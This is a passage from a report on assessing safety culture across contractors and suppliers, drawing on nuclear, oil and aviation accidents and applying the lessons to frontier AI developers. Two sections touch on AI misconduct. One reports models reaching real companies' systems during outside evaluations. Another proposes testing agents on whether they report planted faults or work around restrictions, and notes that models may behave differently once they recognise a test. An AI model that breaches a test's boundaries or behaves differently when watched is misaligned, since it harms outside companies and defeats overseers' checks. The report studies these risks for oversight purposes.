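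The aftermath of Texas City gives her argument some support. BP formed and funded the Baker Panel, which under its charter was not to "seek to affix blame or apportion responsibility for any past event". The Panel said it lacked enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported this more favourably to BP, as a finding of "no evidence" that the company had deliberately skimped. The Chemical Safety Board, which was investigating the accident's causes, blamed "drastic cost-cutting at the Texas City refinery".

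But an assessment of culture can also examine leadership. The Baker Panel criticised BP's leadership from the board down, and found that the company had not effectively held its executives accountable for process safety. Silbey's objection applies most strongly to surveys that ask workers about themselves, and much less to assessments that examine who controls the money. An assessor can address it by asking for the budget and staffing decisions behind every weakness a survey reveals.

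Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who wrote a book about Texas City, *Failure to Learn* (2008), accepts that culture matters but thinks companies are wrong to start with values. He argues that they should first change practices, such as who reports to whom and what bonuses reward, and that values will follow. Reason took a similar view. BP, for example, gave refinery managers wide discretion without making clear what it expected of them on process safety, and it had no senior leader dedicated to process safety in its refining business. A campaign to make workers care more about safety would not have fixed either problem.

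The usual reply is that people may follow a new practice only while somebody is watching. BP had internal standards for inspecting equipment and testing critical alarms, but its refineries did not always meet them on time. Hopkins could answer that a standard nobody follows isn't a practice, and that BP should have given somebody the authority to enforce it. Research has not settled whether culture or practice should change first. In a literature review, PNNL, an American government laboratory, called for more attention to how organisations create and maintain their safety cultures.

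As with Reason's approach, an outsider can check the practices, but finding that a company missed an alarm test doesn't explain why. Staff might have been too busy or too frightened to report a fault, or they might have thought the alarm didn't matter, and each cause needs a different remedy.

### When rewards depend on the score

Any measure of safety becomes less reliable once people stand to gain or lose from the result, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Injury records are an example. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses went unreported. One reason was that workers feared being disciplined or losing a bonus.

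Under-reporting may have made the link between safety climate and injuries look weaker than it is in some published studies. Suppose two depots each have 30 injuries in a year. At the first, workers trust their managers and report 27 of them. At the second, the whole team loses its bonus if more than ten are reported, so workers report ten. A researcher who compared survey scores with these records would find nearly three times as many injuries at the depot with the better culture.

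Survey scores are easy to manipulate. Without anyone lying, a manager whose bonus depends on the result can remind staff that a bad score will hurt everyone, hold the survey in a quiet month or leave out the contractors. Managers can also improve whatever the survey asks about and neglect the rest, such as by holding more safety meetings while the maintenance backlog grows. The score then rises without the plant becoming safer, so a relationship between scores and accidents that researchers found before the bonus existed no longer holds.

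One protection is to keep survey results out of decisions about pay and enforcement, as ONR does by not giving its inspectors results that identify a company. The drawback is that a company can then ignore a bad score. A regulator could instead penalise companies for failing to deal with the problems that a survey reveals. A company with a growing maintenance backlog could then be penalised even if its score was high, and a low score alone would not lead to a penalty. Managers might respond by writing impressive action plans, so inspectors would still have to check the equipment itself, for example by testing alarms.

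## How is safety culture assessed across contractors and suppliers?

Most of the surveys, inspections and panels described so far assess one organisation at a time. Hazardous work often involves many organisations, and an accident can start in the gap between two companies even if each would score well on its own. Investigators have described this problem in detail after accidents and near-failures, but assessors still have few tools designed for it.

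Contract staff are hard to survey. Many leave within months, so few of the people surveyed may still be there when the assessor returns with the results. They also have two sets of managers, their employer's and the client's, so if a contract welder agrees that "senior leaders" care about safety, the assessor can't tell which leaders he means. Contract workers have more reason than permanent employees to keep quiet, because their employer could lose the contract and they could lose their jobs. Each firm also brings its own habits, so a site can have even more subcultures than a single company.

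Divided responsibility also makes assessment harder, because each company's records can be in order while the job as a whole goes wrong. Suppose a plant's managers hire one firm to lay a cable and another to test it. The first firm changes the route and tells the managers, but they forget to tell the second firm, which tests the cable against the old drawing. Neither contractor's files will show that the managers failed to pass on the change.

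### Olkiluoto 3

In 2005, workers in Finland poured the concrete base slab for the reactor building at Olkiluoto 3, a new nuclear plant. The mixture kept clogging the pumps, so they changed it during the pour. The plant's owner, a power company called TVO, was responsible for the plant's safety. TVO and Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, learned of the change only months later, when test results for the finished concrete arrived, according to *STUK's views on operating experiences from construction and commissioning phases of Olkiluoto* (Routamo, 2023).

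The failure to report the change to the concrete was a bigger problem than the concrete itself. According to Nuclear Engineering International, nobody doubted that the concrete would meet the standards, but finding out what had happened stopped work for eight weeks. Adjusting a mixture that blocks the pumps might count as good sense on an ordinary building site, but workers on a nuclear site are supposed to report any departure from the specification before anybody builds on top of it.

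TVO had ordered the plant ready to run from a consortium of Areva and Siemens, which relied on around 2,000 subcontractors. The workers spoke about 20 languages. STUK investigated in 2006 and found that Areva had often chosen the lowest bidders, many of which had never worked on a nuclear project, and had not supervised those inexperienced firms closely. The chain of command from TVO to the subcontractors was also too long, and managers in the middle had no authority to step in when quality slipped.

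STUK's investigators also found that the companies did not share an understanding of how construction could affect nuclear safety. In *Managing Safety In Subcontractor Networks*, Oedewald and Reiman draw on that investigation, their own interviews and later site inspections. They report that most subcontractors thought the safety culture training and slogans were about preventing injuries to workers. Managers did little to correct this misunderstanding because they believed welders and fitters only needed to follow instructions.

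Some foremen could not explain what the part they were building did for the plant's safety, or what might happen if it fell short of the specification. They all knew the rule to report any safety issue to their managers, but a foreman who doesn't know what a part is for can't tell whether a change to it is a safety issue. A survey would probably have missed this, because the foremen could have honestly answered that they reported safety concerns.

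The subcontractors had many documents that listed the requirements but few that explained the reasons for them. Meetings and training could have explained the reasons, but some firms sent only senior managers, many workers did not share a language, and new people kept arriving between monthly sessions. Oedewald and Reiman conclude that safety culture depends on understanding the hazards as well as caring about them, which is a useful addition to definitions based on values and attitudes. An assessor can test this understanding by asking a worker what could go wrong if he skipped a particular step.

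Inspections and paperwork did not solve the problem. Within a few months of the start of construction, inspectors had recorded hundreds of departures from the requirements. The project hired more inspectors, who found more departures, but for a long time nobody looked for patterns in them. At one factory, four of the five large steel forgings for a pressure vessel had to be cast again because a propeller in the cooling pond was not running. TVO, Areva and STUK had all visited the factory without noticing that the propeller had stopped.

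STUK's director general, Laaksonen (2011), concluded in *Lessons for the next NPP projects, as learned from the Olkiluoto 3* that audits are a poor guide to a manufacturer's competence and that certificates "do not always tell the real truth". He thought a workshop's organisation, tools and past products were better signs. He also reported that Areva had trained and audited many suppliers but had not always managed to monitor firms below its main supplier in the supply chain.

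In one of his examples, a plant had two sets of emergency diesel generators, with different equipment so that a single fault could not disable both. But the companies supplying them had separately bought identical air coolers from the same manufacturer, and very cold weather could have stopped both sets. Each supplier could have passed an audit, because only someone who compared their purchases could have seen the weakness.

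TVO began assessing safety culture across the site only after a public complaint. In 2008, a former employee of one of the companies there complained about its culture and the quality of its welding. STUK carried out a series of inspections and then told TVO to monitor the culture of the whole site systematically, even though the consortium was managing the subcontractors.

### The survey on the Deepwater Horizon

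The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. BP was leasing the rig from Transocean, whose staff did much of the work on board. Lloyd's Register, a British firm that inspects and certifies ships and industrial equipment, confirmed to Energy Voice that Transocean had hired it in November 2009 to review the company's safety culture. Four fatal incidents at Transocean had prompted the review.

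Two inspectors from Lloyd's Register were on the rig from 12 to 16 March, five weeks before the explosion. They spoke to at least 40 Transocean workers in focus groups and individual interviews, according to Parker Waichman LLP, a law firm that summarised reporting by the *New York Times*.

The results were mixed, and people have quoted them to support opposite conclusions. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reproduces passages that praise the rig's culture as "robust, largely fair, and inclusive". Almost everyone felt able to raise concerns and expected action on problems the rig's own managers could fix. But Harper's *Spotty Record on Oil Rig Safety* (2010), quoting the *New York Times*, reports that many workers feared reprisals if they reported mistakes, and often saw unsafe behaviour. Some also thought equipment was unreliable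 because drilling took priority over maintenance.

Both accounts could be accurate if the crew trusted their supervisors on the rig but not the company onshore. Workers told the reviewers they had little influence at divisional or corporate level. British inspectors visited four of Transocean's North Sea rigs in 2009 and found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*, although they also praised the company's training and communication.

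The review had two serious gaps, the first of which concerned the type of safety. The crew measured their performance by the number of injuries that kept somebody off work, which is almost useless for judging the risk of a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas from the well. BP had made the same mistake before the explosion at its Texas City refinery. The crew also said that Transocean's process for planning risky tasks was sound, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the company's planning and risk management processes had not been properly put into practice on the rig.

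The other gap was between the companies. On the day of the explosion, 47 of the 126 people on board did not work for Transocean. BP planned the well and Transocean drilled it, so safety depended heavily on how they made decisions together. A 2008 BP presentation proposed a chart dividing responsibility for each major risk between BP and its drilling contractors, but BP never put it into effect. In the final stage of work on the well, the two companies did not assess the hazards of several changes before making them, even though the changes could have weakened the well's defences. Reviewers who looked only at Transocean's culture could find that its crew supported one another and still miss that nobody had settled which company should check a change.

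Better questions might not have prevented the accident, since the summary report for Transocean's North American division is dated 2 July 2010, more than ten weeks after the explosion. Before leaving the site, an assessor who hears that drilling is taking priority over maintenance should tell someone with the power to act.

BP's culture also received a favourable review after the accident. In 2011, an expert's report for the court case concluded that the company had created a "well elaborated safety culture", citing its policies and its efforts to learn from incidents. The report did not assess whether BP had followed those policies on this well.

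### Spirit AeroSystems and the door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates aviation accidents, found that the four bolts that should have held the plug were missing before the accident.

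Spirit AeroSystems, then a separate company, made the aircraft's body for Boeing, building the plug in Malaysia and fitting it in Kansas. The Chronicle's *Key bolts missing when Boeing delivered Alaska blowout jet, NTSB report says* recounts that the body reached Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, on 31 August 2023, and that the next day somebody recorded damage to five rivets beside the plug. Workers opened the plug on 18 September to give access to the rivets, and Spirit's own staff, working inside Boeing's factory, replaced them the next day.

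Nobody made the required record of opening the plug, so Boeing's system listed no job to inspect, and no inspector checked the plug after workers closed it. Boeing's procedures allowed only specially trained technicians to open the plug, but none was working at the time. Only one of the 24 people on Boeing's door team had been trained to remove a plug and had done it before, according to Good Morning America.

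Mobility Engineering Technology's *Preliminary Report Shows 737 Fuselage Bolts Were Missing Before Alaska Airlines Flight* quotes the investigators' description of a photograph that Boeing workers texted that day. It shows the closed plug with no bolts in the three visible places. The workers were discussing how to refit the cabin interior, so they probably weren't looking for bolts.

Spirit's work started the sequence, but the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) gives the probable cause of the accident as Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately. It also criticises the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated problems with its records of removed parts. It was sensible not to blame Spirit, because Spirit's records correctly showed that its workers had replaced the rivets, and only Boeing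 could connect that repair with the open plug.

To learn much about this accident, an assessor would have had to look beyond Spirit's culture, for example by following one repair from the first damage report to the final inspection and asking each company what it told the other. The NTSB concluded that a company needs accurate and continuing data on its safety culture for its safety management and quality control to work together. It also recommended that an independent panel review Boeing's safety culture, as CBS News reported, although the panel that Congress ordered had finished reviewing Boeing's safety management only 16 months earlier.

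### The 2025 study of nuclear construction

About 12,000 people from many different employers work on the construction site of Hinkley Point C, Britain's first new nuclear power station in more than 30 years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asked the engineering company Amentum to study how such projects can build a good safety culture. Amentum's *Improving Safety Culture During the Construction Phase of Nuclear New Build Projects* (2025) combines a literature review with 16 interviews and four focus groups of about 40 people at a construction site.

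Twenty years after the pour at Olkiluoto, the participants still disagreed about what nuclear safety means before a site has any nuclear material. Some thought it meant high-quality work, because mistakes during construction could cause an accident later, and suggested calling it "nuclear quality culture". Others saw an ordinary construction project. The two groups would therefore interpret survey questions about "nuclear safety" differently.

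Participants also disagreed with some of the literature about how closely to manage contractors. They wanted contract staff to have the same training, systems and information as the site owner's employees, whereas earlier research favoured giving contractors more freedom. The builders of London's 2012 Olympic Park let their main contractors develop their own processes, and this seems to have encouraged the contractors to take responsibility for safety. One participant described a uniform culture across a site as "achieving the impossible". An assessor could accept different habits at different firms, as long as all the firms report problems to the same place and stop work for the same reasons.

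Targets caused problems. On one project, supervisors received money for meeting the organisation's goals, and participants thought this made safety worse. Elsewhere, teams had to file a set number of safety reports and produced so many that it became almost impossible to learn from them.

Amentum recommended that site owners and regulators compare the findings with their current practice. It also advised owners to encourage workers to take pride in the project and to reduce safety messages to a few simple ones, and it advised regulators to look for ways to share lessons from construction between projects. These recommendations are reasonable but mild, and none covers how to measure a contractor's culture.

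The researchers also acknowledge that they did not reach "on the ground" workers, the people who matter most. Nine of the 16 interviewees were inspectors, and a contact at the site organised the focus groups, according to Amentum's full report. Researchers who study contractors' culture mainly through inspectors and supervisors could repeat the mistake managers made at Olkiluoto, when they assumed they knew what the welders understood.

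### The AI supply chain

A frontier AI developer depends on several kinds of outside firm. The table describes four, and its last two columns list problems that are plausible but not documented.

| Supplier | What it does for safety | How a poor culture could do harm | Why the developer might not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labellers | Write and rate examples that teach a model how to answer and what to refuse | Workers guess at unclear instructions to keep up their pace | A guess and a careful judgement produce the same kind of label |
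| Outside evaluators | Test whether a model can do dangerous things | Staff set up a test carelessly, or soften a finding to keep a client | The developer reads the final report, not the drafts |
| Security firms | Look for weaknesses and watch for intruders | Staff close alerts without investigating, to meet a target | A quiet month could mean no attacks or missed ones |
| Cloud and data-centre operators | Run the computers that train and store models | A technician skips a check, or managers report a breach late | The operator controls the buildings and many of the records |

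These firms differ in how much power they have to refuse an audit. A labelling company that gets most of its income from one developer can hardly refuse, but its staff may be afraid to say anything critical during the audit. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft can refuse, since they are much bigger than most of their customers and have invested in some of the developers that rent their computers. To assess them, a developer may have to rely on reports by outside auditors, which have the same weakness as the certificates that Laaksonen distrusted.

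A problem like the one with the diesel generators at Olkiluoto could also arise when a developer hires two evaluation firms so that each can catch what the other misses. If both use the same testing software, a fault in it could mislead them both. The developer should ask what its evaluators have in common before counting their reports as two separate pieces of evidence.

### Tests that reached real companies

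In 2026, models made by Meta and Google reached real companies during tests run by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models during tests. Incidents like these involve a developer, the company its model reaches, and often an evaluator, so assessing only the developer would miss part of what happened.

For each incident, an assessor should find out who configured the test, who checked the configuration, who first noticed the problem, and who could have stopped the test. She should also record the date of every message between the companies. In a hypothetical case, a model reaches a real company's system on 1 June. An engineer at the evaluation firm notices on 3 June and tells her manager the next day. The manager, worried about the contract, waits until 18 June to tell the developer, which warns the affected company on 25 June.

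The affected company heard after 24 days, and one manager had the report for 14 of those days. The developer's records would show only that it warned the company within a week of finding out. The assessor would need the evaluator's records and an interview with the engineer to find the longest delay. The engineer would have to trust that her answers wouldn't lead her employer to lose its client.

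Who noticed the problem first also matters. If an engineer found it while reviewing logs, someone was checking. If the affected company had to complain, either no one was checking or someone saw the problem and said nothing. As with staff reports, a disclosure is not in itself evidence of a worse culture.

### Labelling vendors

Most of the public evidence on data labelling comes from journalists. In a January 2023 investigation for *TIME*, Billy Perrigo found that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour for the work.

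Perrigo also described a communication failure much like the one at Olkiluoto. In early 2022, Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of them illegal under American law. Sama said that OpenAI had sent instructions mentioning illegal categories after the work began, and that the Sama staff involved had not put the request through the proper checks. OpenAI said that it had not wanted the illegal material and called the episode a miscommunication. In this case, Sama said, concerns from its East African team did reach executives, who ended the project and then cancelled the rest of its work for OpenAI.

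Some contract workers also get too little training and time. In July 2023, Davey Alba of Bloomberg interviewed contract workers who rated the answers of Google's chatbot, Bard, for as little as $14 an hour. They described minimal training, complicated instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes, including for answers about doses of medicine. A worker who doesn't know the right dose has little chance of finding it in that time, and the rating won't show that the worker was unsure.

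One of these raters, Ed Stackhouse, had written to the US Congress that May to warn that the pace of work could make the chatbot dangerous. Soon afterwards his employer, the labelling company Appen, dismissed him and several colleagues, citing business conditions. Google said that its suppliers, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions. But Stackhouse's warning was about the quality of Google's product, which was Google's concern regardless of who employed him. Even if the dismissals had nothing to do with the letter, other raters could easily have concluded that speaking up was risky.

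Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, had kept confidential project documents for Meta, Google and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. An assessor could have found this by trying to open a sample of the files from an outside computer, but might not have found it by visiting the company's offices.

These reports cover a few firms, and workers with complaints are more likely to talk to journalists. Conditions also vary widely, since labelling companies now hire doctors, lawyers and programmers for much higher pay. The reports are good evidence that these problems have occurred, but not of how common they are. A developer could find out by surveying its vendors' workers.

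### What a developer could demand and check

A developer has the most influence over a supplier before they sign a contract. Laaksonen recommended that nuclear contracts cover working practices as well as the product, including how suppliers report problems and tell one another about agreed changes. The same requirements should pass unchanged to every firm down the chain, in words the people doing the work can understand. He also advised matching oversight to the importance of the work. A developer with hundreds of suppliers could concentrate on those that test for dangerous capabilities or have access to its models.

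**Competence records.** A developer's records of who is qualified for each safety-critical role should include its suppliers' staff. The experience at Olkiluoto suggests that assessors should also talk briefly with these staff. For example, an assessor could ask the engineer who configures a test why the model must not reach the internet, what might happen if it did, and whom she would call. If she knows the rule but not the reason for it, she may not recognise an unusual case that the rule doesn't cover. For labellers, the developer can mix examples with known answers into their work and check whether they flag the ones that the instructions don't cover.

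**The right to audit** should extend to the supplier's own subcontractors and allow the developer to watch people work, since three organisations visited the factory in the forging case without noticing the broken propeller. The developer could also trace one job, such as a test, from the first request to the final report across every company involved. A supplier may reasonably object that auditors could see other clients' secrets. An independent auditor who reports only on safety can reduce that risk.

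Contract workers need a way to report problems directly to the developer, without going through a manager who fears losing the client. The contract should forbid the supplier from punishing anyone who does so, and the developer should promise not to drop suppliers for reporting their own mistakes. An assessor can check that promise by looking at which suppliers had their contracts renewed after they reported mistakes. Labellers paid per task lose money when they stop to report a problem, so the developer should pay for that time.

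She can also compare contract staff's share of the reports with their share of the work. If they do 40% of the work on a testing system but file 2% of the reports, they may be afraid to report or may not know what to report. Setting them a reporting quota would be a mistake, given what happened on the sites that Amentum studied.

Britain's nuclear safety culture survey goes to contractors as well as employees. A developer using a similar survey would need separate statements about the worker's own managers and the developer's managers, and should report contractors' results separately from employees'. Suppose 1,000 employees give an average score of 3.9 out of 5 for confidence that their concerns lead to action, and 250 contracted labellers give 2.7. The combined score of 3.66 is almost exactly the average for a British nuclear organisation, and it would hide the labellers' low confidence.

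Companies may resist some of this for legal reasons. In the United States, a company that controls the working conditions of a supplier's staff can become their joint employer, with duties over pay and union bargaining, so its lawyers may advise it to limit its involvement with them. A survey run by an independent body would be easier to defend than one run by the developer. Labellers who work for several developers in the same month would also only have to answer it once.

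## How do conditions at frontier AI developers differ from those in high-hazard industries?

The established methods for assessing safety culture come from industries with licensed operators, settled procedures and decades of accident reports. Frontier AI developers lack most of these, so an assessor can't apply a nuclear survey or a railway inspection to them unchanged. The table lists the conditions the established methods rely on and the methods most weakened when those conditions are missing.

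| Condition | At frontier AI developers in late 2026 | What suffers most |
|---|---|---|
| A licensing regulator with inspectors | Absent in the United States | Ratings by inspectors, such as RM3, and any check of survey scores against them |
| An agreed account of how accidents happen | Absent | Survey statements that refer simply to "safety" |
| Stable technology and procedures | Absent | Document reviews, questions about following procedures |
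| A long record of incidents | Many recent incidents, little history | Tests of whether scores predict failures |
| Many comparable sites | About half a dozen leading companies | Benchmarks |
| Certified staff | Absent | Checks of competence records |
| Long tenure | Rare | Repeat surveys |

### Regulators and inspectors

An American nuclear plant needs a licence from the NRC, but no American company needs one to train or release an AI model. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the federal government has preferred voluntary safeguards, and bills that would require independent audits have not become law. But California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. A New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

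California lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this as a way to learn about the risks before writing stricter rules. It is a reasonable starting point, since the companies have much of the expertise. But checking a company's documents can miss problems that watching its staff work would reveal. British rail inspectors, for example, often find arrangements that exist only on paper.

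Two proposals would bring outsiders closer to AI developers. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to obtain federal charters and appoint independent chief safety officers who report to the board, but she has not introduced this as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Anthropic has drafted a bill under which registered outside evaluators would regularly review each developer. Only a federal judge could halt a model under the bill, according to the law firm Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Either proposal could produce people who know several developers well enough to rate them. Researchers would need such people to repeat the NISCI's comparison with inspectors' ratings. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but it is not yet clear what they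 will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Companies could also inspect one another, as American nuclear operators have done through INPO since Three Mile Island. David Victor, a professor who sits on INPO's advisory board, recommends this in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). He expects few AI companies to lend their best engineers or risk leaking their secrets, so he suggests hiring concerned engineers as full-time reviewers. That would solve the staffing problem, but the reviewers would still carry knowledge between rivals. American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies in 1979, so they had much less to lose by letting one another inspect their plants.

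### Accidents, technology and the incident record

People in AI don't agree on what an accident would look like, whereas nuclear operators and inspectors both know that a reactor without cooling will overheat, so they can agree on which pumps matter. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject that focus in *Unsafe at any AUC* and want "AI safety" to mean preventing harm from systems already in use. One of their examples is software that allocated health care and underestimated how ill Black patients were.

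The word "safety" is even more ambiguous in an AI company than at a nuclear site, since one employee may be thinking of an escaped model and another of biased software. A survey for AI developers would therefore need to name the hazard in each statement.

AI technology also changes faster than assessments are repeated. The British regulator expects a full self-assessment of a nuclear company every five years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that models reach top scores within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

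A procedure written for one model may not suit the next, so an engineer who departs from it could be careless or right. Survey questions about compliance can't distinguish the two. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, an essay on safety rules in AI companies, says that people learn to ignore rules when nobody can show that the protocol is correct.

Software is easier to assess in one respect, because programmers' tools automatically keep a history of every change. But Kroll and colleagues point out that companies record the reasons for changing a requirement only haphazardly, if at all. An assessor may therefore see exactly which line of code changed, and when, without learning who accepted the risk.

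OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including some in internal tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. But AI developers lack consistent historical data like the performance measures that Morrow and colleagues used for American nuclear plants. Disasters are too rare to test a culture score against, and nobody yet knows which smaller AI failures are warnings of a large one.

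### Few companies and short careers

Stanford HAI placed six companies in the top tier of one popular ranking of models in March 2026. With only six companies, a single company's score could noticeably shift a benchmark based on their average. If five scored 3.8 out of 5 and the other scored 2.6, the weakest company's score would lower its own benchmark from 3.8 to 3.6. Publishing the scores without names would offer little anonymity, because insiders could often guess which company was which.

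Besides the lack of licences, it is becoming less clear whose competence an assessor should check. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic says that its managers now make twice as many changes to its code as before, and that other employees who are not engineers also write and deploy code. An assessor who examined only the engineering department would miss these employees.

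Staff have also had little time to absorb a culture. When David Robinson left OpenAI in 2026 after three and a half years, he was one of its longest-serving employees, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and has more than 5,000 employees.

Fast growth makes repeat surveys hard to interpret. Suppose a company grows from 1,000 to 5,000 people in two years, and its average score for openness falls from 4.0 to 3.6. The original staff might still give it 4.0 while the 4,000 newcomers give it 3.5. The average would then have fallen without anyone changing their opinion, although the company's culture might still have changed. Reporting the results by length of service would show the difference between the two groups.

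Job mobility may help people speak up, since an AI researcher with several job offers has less to fear from an angry manager than a contract welder does. However, Kroll and colleagues note that leading experts change employers over how seriously a company takes safety. If the most worried people resign, the next survey score could rise because they are no longer answering.

### Competition, shares and secrecy

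Aircraft makers and oil companies also compete, but the leading AI models are unusually closely matched, and their makers replace them quickly. In Stanford HAI's figures, the first company led the fourth by 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. Under the standard formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−22/400)), people would prefer the first company's answer to the fourth's only about 53% of the time. A company that delays a launch by a few months could easily lose its place.

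Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* describes AI companies as hostages of one another, because recklessness at one puts pressure on the rest. A company can't remove this pressure by improving its own culture, but an assessor can find out how the company responds to it, for example by comparing how long it tested models just after a rival's launch and at other times.

Many employees also have a personal stake in the share price. Nolan reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion, then slipped towards $1 trillion. An employee whose shares were worth $2 million at the end of that day would have had about $1.1 million after a fall to $1 trillion. Because a delayed launch could also lower the value of her shares, she has a reason to avoid one even without pressure from a manager. Owning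 shares could also make her more cautious, since a serious accident might cost her more than a delay would, but a delay would cost her money immediately, while the accident might never happen.

Nolan's sources, including three former employees, say that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. The company says it remains true to its vision. Either way, an assessor who looks only at salaries and bonuses, as the Boeing panel did with executives' bonuses, could miss the larger incentive.

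Secrecy is a problem even for assessors whom a company invites in. Anthropic gave METR internal data and staff interviews for its study of the pace of development, then redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful before publication. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged, "We redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks.

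His second reason has no close parallel in nuclear safety, where sharing a lesson from one plant rarely makes another more dangerous. The reason may be sound, but a company that wanted to hide something could also give it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025) argue that such opacity makes a developer's safety claims hard to verify. An assessor can reduce the problem by agreeing with the company, before the work starts, on what it may remove.

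### When the researcher is also the operator

In nuclear power, one company usually designs a reactor and another runs it. At an AI developer, the same researcher may invent a training method, run it and judge the result, so Schein's distinction between engineers and operators, each group with its own assumptions, largely disappears.

When researchers run their own experiments, assessors lose some useful opportunities for observation, such as the shift handover. At a power station, an assessor can watch a handover and hear what the outgoing shift thinks the incoming one needs to know. Accidents can also happen before a product exists, as the tests that reached real companies showed, so an assessor who starts with the decision to release a model may start too late. Assessors would do better to watch how researchers set up an experiment and who else has to agree before they run it.

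### AI agents in the workforce

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, now do much of the work at some developers. The companies report these figures about themselves, and outsiders have checked few of them:

- Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.
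- Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, and an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.
- Business Today reports that agents at Anthropic began working more hours in total than humans in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed individually worked six times as many hours as the employees did.
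- OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

At Anthropic's ratio, an employee who works 40 hours directs agents that work 240. A survey of employees would cover the people who work one-seventh of the combined hours. Hours exaggerate the agents' influence, because agents spend about 80% of a session waiting for human input. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements. Even so, a survey of employees would no longer describe everything that can cause or prevent an accident.

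An assessor could give AI agents a task with a planted fault and count how often they report it, ignore it or work around a restriction. She would learn little from asking a model whether it feels free to raise concerns. She could repeat the test a thousand times, which would be impossible with human staff. Its main weakness is that models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently outside them.

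The assessor should also look at the people who supervise the agents. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, and reviewers with a long queue have a reason to approve changes quickly. The automated reviewer helps, but Anthropic found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. A Claude reviewer may also miss the same kinds of errors as the Claude model that wrote the code.

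### What carries over

The pressures on people at AI developers are much more like those in high-hazard industries. Kroll and colleagues find the same organisational failings behind disasters in several industries, and see them in AI companies too. One is production pressure. The US Navy, for example, cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner, and the submarine later sank.

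Another is drift, in which people get used to departures from the rules because nothing bad has happened yet. NASA had flown shuttles with damaged seals before the *Challenger* exploded in 1986. The AI equivalent might be a monitoring alarm that goes off every day, so engineers start to ignore it.

Organisations also suppress bad news. When an internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt Silicon Valley Bank, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. An AI company could do the same by relaxing a safety threshold after a model fails to meet it. An assessor can look for this by comparing the dates of test results and threshold changes. Questions about whether people fear speaking up also need little adaptation for AI companies, since a researcher can fear her manager's reaction as much as a reactor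 operator can.

### Manheim's case for a culture of safety

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Safety culture for AI is important* (2023) that other safety measures depend on culture. Audits and standards help people who care about safety, but they become box-ticking when people don't, as when car makers cheat on emissions tests.

Manheim gave several reasons why a safety culture would be hard to build in AI. Pilots and plant workers face the dangers of their own work, while most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on other people. Safety cultures usually rely on routines such as checklists and drills, which suit known dangers better than new ones. AI companies also inherited habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that value speed. To give staff routines to practise, Manheim suggested risk analysis, audits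 and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

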